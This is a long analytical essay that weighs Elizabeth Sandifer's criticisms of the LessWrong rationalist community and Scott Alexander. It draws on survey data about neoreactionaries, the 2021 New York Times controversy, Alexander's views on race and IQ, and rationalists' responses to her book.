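Finley (2013), in *Geeks for Monarchy*, told TechCrunch readers they might have seen neoreactionaries on LessWrong having "cryptic conversations" about Moldbug and the Cathedral. Sandifer wrote in 2016 that, according to numerous people who were there, a "significant chunk" of the community had been vocally neoreactionary and a larger chunk had been willing to take the ideas seriously. LessWrong surveyed its users, so Sandifer's first claim can be checked. The figures below come from *2012 Survey Results* (2012), *2014 Survey Results* and *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis Part Four* (2016). The 2016 total covers only people in a table of charitable donations by political group.

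| Year | People | Label | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 1,195 | Reactionary | 30 | 2.5% |
| 2012, separate question | 1,195 | Moldbuggian | 19 | 1.6% |
| 2014 | 1,503 | Neoreactionary | 29 | 1.9% |
| 2016 | 1,515 | Neoreactionary | 28 | 1.8% |

Neoreactionaries were a small share of LessWrong users, about one in fifty. Yudkowsky cited the 2.5% figure when he denied that Moldbug was popular on the site, and said that the old comments on Overcoming Bias were enough to explain any excess over the general population. In a 2014 thread, *Neo-reactionaries, why are you neo-reactionary?*, a commenter who was evidently Alexander put the number at "like ten of them here total". He warned that every discussion of the subject made outsiders more certain that the site was full of neoreactionaries. Roughly a third of those surveyed only read the forum, and his estimate was too low if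 it included such people.

But LessWrong mattered a great deal to neoreaction, even though neoreactionaries were a tiny part of LessWrong. Alexander later described the movement as a few hundred people who spent too much time online. If he is roughly right, the 29 in the 2014 survey were something like a tenth of all neoreactionaries, though the comparison is loose because ticking a box takes less commitment than joining a movement. Reactionaries even outnumbered conservatives, by 30 to 24, on the 2012 question that offered both labels. So Sandifer is right in her more careful claim, that neoreactionaries' share of LessWrong was disproportionate compared with the rest of the world.

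### Did rationalist habits make people receptive?

The 2014 thread, which drew 621 comments, supports the second part of Sandifer's claim, about people who weren't neoreactionaries but enjoyed the discussion. A head count doesn't settle that part. One user observed that posts beginning "I am not a neoreactionary, but..." seemed to outnumber posts by actual neoreactionaries, and called the idea of a patriarchal, racially stratified monarchy "catnip around here". He thought it appealed to people because most communities couldn't even have the debate. This worried him enough that he limited himself to one comment a month on the subject. Another user warned against reading too much into the votes, since he had approved a neoreactionary's answer because it was clear, not because he agreed.

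A third commenter argued that LessWrong's ideas had prepared intelligent liberals for neoreaction. In this account, readers learned that the universe has no built-in tendency towards justice, which made it easier to accept inequality as a fact of nature. They learned to think about systems that pursue a goal, and could then easily come to call democracy a system that pursues the wrong one. They learned from game theory to look at voters and politicians in terms of incentives, and they also learned that taboos can hide truths.

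None of this leads to monarchy. A dictatorship also has bad incentives, and someone who learns to distrust taboos can also distrust a king's. Few LessWrong users seem to have followed the path. In the site's 2014 survey, 39% called themselves social democrats, 28% liberals, 25% libertarians and 4.5% conservatives. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated feminism 3.67 and immigration 4 on average. They gave an average of 2.93 to "human biodiversity", a term popular with neoreactionaries for supposed genetic differences between ethnic groups, and at least a quarter of those who answered chose 4 or 5. Openness to this neoreactionary idea therefore went well beyond the 29 people who accepted the label.

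It is harder to say that rationalist habits caused the openness. LessWrong and Moldbug may have appealed to the same contrarians, who would have found both anyway. Gerard made a weaker but more plausible case in the 2014 thread. He said that for a long time LessWrong was the only place outside a few neoreactionary blogs where anyone would come across these ideas. Even people who found the ideas repellent were helping them circulate.

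Alexander's experience shows how hard it was to do otherwise. In 2013 he wrote a long, sympathetic summary of neoreaction, and then the *Anti-Reactionary FAQ*, a rebuttal of about 30,000 words. Sandifer considers the summary one of the better ones but the rebuttal "bogged down in tiny details". Yudkowsky explicitly repudiated neoreaction and, according to RationalWiki, cited the rebuttal. The neoreactionaries took offence and left LessWrong, many of them for the comments on Alexander's blog. In his retrospective, Alexander says that both supporters and enemies of the movement assumed he liked it because he engaged with it, and that the enemies tried to get him cancelled. He tentatively concludes that engaging wasn't worth it. He had also encouraged some of this in the 2014 comment, by inviting people who wanted to discuss neoreaction to do so on his blog.

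### From "one of the good guys" to a network

In her May 2016 post, Sandifer replied to people who thought she was smearing the rationalists, a worry Yudkowsky had also raised. She wrote that he "is not a neoreactionary" and apologised for anything that had suggested otherwise. She added that the book also discusses Frantz Fanon, and nobody would conclude from this that Land is black. She included Yudkowsky because she needed someone who wasn't evil, and she called him "one of the good guys", like Ned Stark, the honourable lord who is beheaded in *Game of Thrones*. One of the people complaining was nydwracu, a blogger active in both circles. He said in the comments that about two-thirds of the rationalists had blocked him, so the overlap was not always friendly.

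By 2022 her tone had changed. When Robinson said the rationalist community had drifted into "sometimes fascist beliefs" and was influential in Silicon Valley, Sandifer answered "Hugely so" and did not object to the description. She called Alexander a gateway to fascist ideas. After mentioning Musk, Thiel, Yarvin and Yudkowsky together, she said, "There's a network of people here who are increasingly powerful". Near the end she said all the people she had been describing were very stupid and taking over the world. Taken literally, that includes Yudkowsky, whom she had treated as the good guy in 2016.

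She never quite said that rationalism itself is reactionary, and she would have had trouble defending that claim. Yudkowsky's methods for revising beliefs imply nothing about who should govern, and most of his readers were on the left or libertarian. But a listener who knew only the interview could easily think she had made the claim. The network consists mainly of Thiel's money and some shared acquaintances, which are much better evidence about Thiel than about what rationalists believe.

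### Neoreaction near power

When Robinson interviewed her, J.D. Vance was running for the Senate and praising Yarvin's ideas. *Vanity Fair* had reported Vance's view that the next president should replace government employees with loyalists and ignore any courts that tried to stop the replacements. Vance has since become vice president. As of March 2026, Wikipedia's article *Dark Enlightenment* lists Vance, Michael Anton and the strategist Steve Bannon among the figures around Trump with whom neoreaction has gained traction.

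Sandifer was therefore right to take Moldbug's readers seriously in 2016, even though she thought his ideas were stupid. Alexander called neoreaction "stillborn", which now looks wrong about Yarvin's influence, but he had a better argument about its ideas. Neoreactionaries wanted a competent elite to rule ordinary people, but in 2016 the right chose a populist who attacked elites. In *Moldbug Sold Out*, Alexander adds that the early Moldbug feared right-wing populism as the road to Hitler. Moldbug wanted a ruler who had never sought votes, a board that could remove him, and many small states that people could leave. Trump has provided none of these, and Alexander accuses Yarvin of dropping these safeguards in the hope of a political victory.

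Powerful people can admire a writer without carrying out his programme, but Sandifer tends to treat the two as the same. She told Robinson that Florida's restrictions on teaching could be "linearly traced" back to Yarvin through "many, many steps", but the only step she gave was that he also thinks education is where the left gets its power. American conservatives were fighting over schools long before Yarvin started blogging.

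Yarvin's rise is also weak evidence about the rationalists. Vance, Bannon and Anton did not come from the LessWrong community. Vance is connected to Yarvin through Thiel, who was close to both men, and that connection would probably exist even if Yudkowsky had never started a forum.

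## What does she say about Scott Alexander's writing, and how have rationalists answered her?

Sandifer has attacked Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist and blogger who summarised neoreaction and then rebutted it, more harshly than she has attacked any other rationalist. She published her main essay on him in February 2021, a week after The New York Times ran a critical article about his blog. Rationalists had begun answering her five years earlier, when she sent them review copies of her book.

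### The New York Times article

Alexander started blogging in college and left out his surname, Siskind, to stay anonymous. In 2020 New York Times reporter Cade Metz told him a planned article about his blog, Slate Star Codex, would reveal his name. In *Statement on New York Times Article*, Alexander says he objected because patients shouldn't be able to read their psychiatrist's daily thoughts, and because he feared for his safety. He deleted the blog in protest, and 513,000 people read the post he put in its place. He then quit his job and began writing again under his full name.

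In his article "Silicon Valley's Safe Space", published on 13 February 2021, Metz called the blog a window into the Silicon Valley psyche and wrote that white supremacists and neo-fascists were among the voices there. The writer Noah Smith quotes these lines in *Silicon Valley isn't full of fascists* and calls the resulting picture a misconception.

The most disputed passage concerned Charles Murray, whose book *The Bell Curve* proposed a link between race and IQ. Metz wrote that Alexander had "aligned himself" with Murray in one post, and in another had pointed out that Murray believes Black people are genetically less intelligent. Alexander replied that he had agreed with Murray about something else, that poor people need a guaranteed income more than advice to learn to code.

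Many readers thought the article made its case through hints. Matthew Yglesias, in *In defense of interesting writing on controversial topics*, described it as a kind of syllogism that starts from the blog's popularity with influential people in Silicon Valley and adds its unwelcome posts on race and gender. Boing Boing's *Silicon Valley investor called for far right mob to harass vulnerable journalists* (2021) treated the far-right sympathies of technology magnates as a serious subject, but called the article a mess that relied on implication.

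Alexander believes the Times was punishing him for the row over his name, and Reason's *What The New York Times' Hit Piece on Slate Star Codex Says* also treats the article as an attack. *The Framers and the Framed*, a blog post by someone who helped organise a petition on Alexander's behalf, instead attributes the article to a reporter with little time who fitted an unfamiliar community into a story his editors already wanted to tell. This explanation is easier to believe, since few people at the paper would have heard of the blog.

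In March 2024 a rationalist writing as ZMD put the objection about Murray to Metz in person. In *My Interview With Cade Metz on His Reporting About Slate Star Codex*, Metz answers that what he wrote was true and that he had a lot of reporting behind it that didn't necessarily make it into the story. But a true sentence can mislead, and readers can't weigh evidence that the paper didn't print. Metz may still have been right about Alexander's views, because better evidence than his came out after the article.

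### "The Beigeness"

Sandifer joined the dispute on 20 February, broadly on the side of the Times, with "The Beigeness, or How to Kill People with Bad Writing: The Scott Alexander Method". She criticizes Alexander's prose, which she considers typical of a larger style. According to the extract in *Scott Alexander Siskind & Slate Star Codex* (2024), a hostile blog post that its author has kept expanding, she calls this style "logorrheic beigeness", roughly a flood of bland words. She says it makes readers feel intelligent because they have spent a long time thinking about something serious, even though Alexander tells them very little from one moment to the next.

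Sandifer argues that Alexander tends to imply his conclusions through analogies and omissions, and that he can make a weak argument look respectable by putting it beside a worse one. She considers each fault small, but says that over a whole essay they add up to banality at best and "something deeply destructive" at worst. She adds that the length makes clear proof hard to find, "which is of course the point".

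That last step is risky because it lets a critic treat the absence of a damning sentence as further evidence of guilt. A critic can avoid this by showing which words in a passage lead the reader to the unstated conclusion.

Alexander's paragraph about Murray is a fair test of Sandifer's way of reading him, since he reprinted it to show that it was harmless. Most of it is plain. He says that he and Murray both doubt that a 55-year-old Kentucky trucker can learn to code, and he ends by endorsing a basic income. But he also writes that neither of them "would dare reduce all class differences to heredity". A writer who thought heredity irrelevant wouldn't need the word "all". The sentence leaves room for heredity to explain a good deal, even though it sounds like a disclaimer. Sandifer's approach does reveal something a quick reader would miss, but it is a view about class, and the paragraph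 never mentions race.

A later post suits her argument better, because in it Alexander reads another writer in almost the same way Sandifer reads him. In 2024 Alexander reviewed a book against civil rights law by the right-wing writer Richard Hanania. Hanania had criticised people who talk about race and IQ for misunderstanding politics and their own motives, and Alexander remarked that a careful reader might notice what Hanania didn't say they were wrong about. Alexander inferred that Hanania probably agreed with them and thought it unwise to say so.

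Alexander then said in a parenthesis that he sympathised with some of these positions and placed "medium probability on some weak forms of them". The review runs to about 7,500 words, so Sandifer could fairly say that he made an important admission easy to miss, though he did state it explicitly.

Her charge of shoddiness also holds up on subjects unrelated to race. The blogger Kevin Drum pointed out that Alexander wrote that the US Food and Drug Administration does stupid and destructive things "every single hour of every single day" and then, when challenged, wrote that it usually carries out its mandate well. Someone reading the two posts weeks apart might easily accept both.

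It is harder to show that Alexander writes at length to conceal anything. He has said that a post takes him a couple of hours, and that he doesn't see why people can't write the way they speak. Someone who works like that will produce long, loose essays without planning to hide anything in them. He does plan how to keep people reading. In *Nonfiction Writing Advice*, he recommends pictures, links, italics and sentences of varied length, and he jokes about how bored his own readers must be. These devices work as well for a good argument as for a bad one, and they make "beige" an odd word for his style.

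Even so, Sandifer's essay is one of the few attempts to assess rationalist writing as literature. Asterisk's *Rat Traps* treats this writing as a literary genre that began around Overcoming Bias, and complains that it still hasn't received a long-overdue assessment despite its influence in Silicon Valley.

### Her charges about race and IQ

Sandifer has also listed what she thinks any good overview of Alexander must include. She says he came out of a community of hobbyists who try to reinvent academic disciplines from scratch, occasionally ask an interesting question, and mostly repeat well-known errors. She places him in a part of that community "seduced" by pseudoscience about race and genetics. She also says his blog is a good place for white nationalists to recruit, and that he can't plausibly claim not to know this. In this version she leaves his motives open, writing that he is good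 at looking like an innocent who is only asking questions, and "maybe he actually is".

She was much less cautious in her 2022 interview with Robinson. A thread titled *Elizabeth Sandifer on the neoreactionaries*, from a forum that mocks rationalists, reproduces her remarks about Alexander. She says that he has openly called himself "a race eugenicist who believes that IQ is heritable", but also that he "plays a little coy in public" and is privately a "racist authoritarian". Her claim that he has been open about this belief is hard to reconcile with her claim that he is coy about it.

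Her wording also treats two claims about heredity as one. Most researchers accept that genes help explain why individuals within a population differ in IQ, but it doesn't follow that genes explain a difference in average scores between two populations. If a gardener sows the same mixed seed in rich soil and in poor soil, genes will account for much of the variation within each bed, but the soil will account for the whole difference between the beds. Only the claim about differences between racial groups supports what she says about Alexander.

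The best evidence for that claim is an e-mail Alexander sent in 2014 to Topher Brennan, an acquaintance who had criticised the rationalists' dealings with neoreactionaries. Brennan published it in 2021 because he thought Alexander's defenders were unfairly calling Metz dishonest. *Scott Alexander Siskind & Slate Star Codex* reprints the e-mail, in which Alexander says that "HBD" (human biodiversity) is "probably partially correct or at least very non-provably not-correct" and asks Brennan never to tell anyone he said so. Brennan says Alexander hadn't asked for confidentiality before sending it.

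The e-mail also changes how Alexander's essays on neoreaction look. In it, he describes the movement's output as "a vast stream of garbage with occasional nuggets of absolute gold". He wants to spread the good parts, and thinks the best way is to criticise the stupid parts while mentioning what he appreciates. He also notes that posts about neoreaction or gender bring him about five times his usual traffic. His rebuttal could still have been sincere. He calls becoming a reactionary stupid, and he hopes his criticism will persuade the movement to drop its talk of monarchy and feudalism.

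Sandifer was right that Alexander had been coy. His reply to the Times looks evasive beside the e-mail, because he called Murray's views on race offensive and objected to the suggestion that he shared them, but did not say what he himself thought about race and IQ. The Times had some basis for its suspicion, though it chose bad evidence to support it.

"Eugenicist" has some basis too. Alexander once wrote that he liked "both basic income guarantees and eugenics", though he disliked paying the income only to people who agreed to sterilisation, because it came too close to coercion. In 2012 he said he would probably donate to a charity that paid drug addicts to be sterilised. Neither remark mentions race. "Authoritarian" has much less support. Alexander says he is a Democrat who voted for Joe Biden and, as he recalls, for Elizabeth Warren in the primary. In 2017 he also linked to an article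 that called the idea of inferior people abhorrent, and said its label "hereditarian left" was about as close as he would get to a name for his own position. People can reasonably call his views on genetics racist, but Sandifer's phrase suggests that he wants some kind of racial dictatorship, and nothing in these texts supports that.

Her claim about recruitment needs different evidence, because a blog could lead people to the far right whatever its author believes. She told Robinson that people on the blog's Reddit forum were posting a well-known white nationalist slogan. This shows that white nationalists were there, but not that the blog had converted anyone. The journalist Kelsey Piper, whom Metz consulted, says she suggested he test the "gateway" theory against the blog's annual reader surveys or the traffic to right-wing sites. A survey that followed the same readers for several years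 would be a better test.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, a friend of the blog, gave a weaker answer. In *A grand anticlimax* (2021), he agreed that rationalism is a "gateway drug" to dangerous beliefs, but only because some people who learn to think for themselves will think bad things. That defense would excuse any blog. Alexander told Brennan that he wanted to spread some of the neoreactionaries' ideas, so it is reasonable to ask how many readers adopted the others.

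### How rationalists received the book

Sandifer collected the early reactions to *Neoreaction a Basilisk*, most of them from rationalists, on Eruditorum Press while the crowdfunding campaign was still running. Yudkowsky told everyone to stop talking about the book, which he referred to only as "[CENSORED]". Sandifer replied that he was at least consistent in his reaction to basilisks, and that she was sure it would work just as well this time. The joke is good, but the comparison is weak. With Roko's post, Yudkowsky had feared that the idea itself might harm people. Someone who thinks a hostile book is unfair has an ordinary reason not to publicize it, and the capitals may have been a joke of his own.

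Other rationalists wrote about the book at great length. The Tumblr blogger and fiction writer nostalgebraist published a long series of posts with a mixed verdict. Sandifer called them thoroughly good reading and strengthened a few passages in her draft in response. She also suggested that such a long and nuanced response was enough to justify the book. That is too convenient, because a bad book can also provoke a long response. Her revisions are more to her credit, since they show that she found some of the criticism useful.

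A second Tumblr user, psybersecurity, wrote a review in three parts. Sandifer considered the main part a "good bad review", whose author had made a serious effort to understand the book and had sensible reasons for disliking it. In another part, "Pwning Sandifer", psybersecurity tried to deconstruct her in return. She rated the attempt "middling", which she thought was very good for a beginner. Sandifer's use of the horror writer Thomas Ligotti seems to have upset psybersecurity most, who ends up calling him "nothing more than pure unadulterated evil". Sandifer found this entertaining, but it is a moral objection, and grading the reviewer's technique doesn't answer it.

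A third reviewer, socialjusticemunchkin, imitated her style in a review of roughly ten parts and deliberately left out Part 9, as a joke about Moldbug never writing Part 9c of his *Gentle Introduction to Unqualified Reservations*. Sandifer thought the joke reasonably clever. All three exchanges were playful, and in her replies she judged how well the reviewers wrote but hardly mentioned what they thought she had got wrong. Rationalists made more precise objections elsewhere. Rob Bensinger, for example, disputed the comparison between Roko's basilisk and Pascal's wager.

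The book's reputation also put off at least one person who shared many of Sandifer's interests, from *Doctor Who* to continental philosophy. On StoryGraph, mesh_cos recalls avoiding it as a student because all the discussion they had seen suggested that it deliberately misread rationalist culture, which they associated with queerness, scientific literacy and a willingness to change one's mind.

### Sneering

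Rationalists often call this kind of criticism sneering, meaning that the critic mocks their ideas instead of arguing against them point by point. Some critics adopted the word, as in SneerClub, a Reddit forum where users post rationalists' writing and make fun of it. SneerClub split off from a larger forum about bad philosophy because so many posts there were about rationalists.

David Gerard, Sandifer's editor, connects her book to this tradition. She told Robinson that people know about Roko's basilisk only because Gerard saved the transcripts and put them on RationalWiki. She added that he was therefore "single-handedly responsible" for Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter, since Musk met the singer Grimes through a joke about the basilisk. In his e-mail, Alexander says RationalWiki's articles are almost never outrageously wrong, but that a reader who already knows homeopathy doesn't work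 learns nothing from them. That criticism applies to much debunking, but not to the basilisk transcripts, which outsiders could not easily have found anywhere else.

Aaronson, whom SneerClub has often attacked, argues against the forum from personal experience in *De-sneering my life*. He describes one of his most persistent critics joining a discussion in memory of the mathematician Michael Atiyah, days after Atiyah's death, to insult him. He concludes that such people are angry, depressed and pathetic. The behavior he describes is ugly, but his conclusion is also a sneer, and it has no bearing on whether their criticisms of him were correct.

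Sandifer's admirers on SneerClub, a forum that mocks rationalists, were willing to check what she said. In a thread about her interview with Robinson, where she was called "a gift and a treasure", one user corrected her account of where Moldbug found his first readers. He had started his own blog in April 2007 with a piece based on a guest post for another site, where readers already knew him. The earliest trace of him that the user found on Overcoming Bias was from that July. Another user accepted the correction.

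Her own mockery varies in quality. She told Robinson's listeners that almost anything, including staring at a wall, was a better use of their time than reading Yarvin. That isn't an argument, but she had already made hers in the book, where she says she gave him as much intellectual respect as she could before she "took it out back and shot it". People who doubt her can check the passages she discusses.

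Her argument is weaker when she tells Robinson that rationalists believe they are infallible, at least collectively. They named their forum LessWrong, and ZMD began the interview with Metz by explaining that criticism is good because it helps people improve. Alexander keeps a public list of his mistakes, which had 57 entries when Alexandros Marinos, a critic of his posts on the drug ivermectin, counted them. Marinos also says that it took almost a year to get one correction. Sandifer could have used complaints like that to argue that rationalists fall short of their own standards, which would have been much harder to refute.

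The passage on Alexander has the same fault. She calls him a racist authoritarian and adds, "I absolutely believe this", but gives listeners nothing to check. She then turns to the slogan on Reddit, which is evidence about some of his readers. It is relevant if she means only that his blog attracts white nationalists, but using it to prove what he thinks would be guilt by association.

Sandifer defends refusing to debate pseudoscience about race by saying it should be treated like climate denial. Nobody has to reargue atmospheric physics with every sceptic, and a patient reply can make a settled question look open. *Scott Alexander Siskind & Slate Star Codex* quotes a comment by a writer called Aelkus, who adds that Alexander should have known this, because some of his best essays warn how persuasive cranks can be. Believers in "race realism" arrive with many graphs and studies, and care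 about the subject far more than the people they argue with. Alexander thought he was safe from such persuasion, and told Brennan that the garbage in neoreactionary writing didn't matter "because I can tune it out".

But the comparison with climate denial works only because scientists have answered the deniers in detail, where doubtful readers can find the answers. Alexander said he read neoreactionaries partly because almost nobody else would discuss race and IQ or the taboo around it, and he called the public response to the subject "abysmally horrible". He might have listened to a geneticist who explained where the argument fails, but contempt for the people making it was already one of his reasons for taking them seriously.
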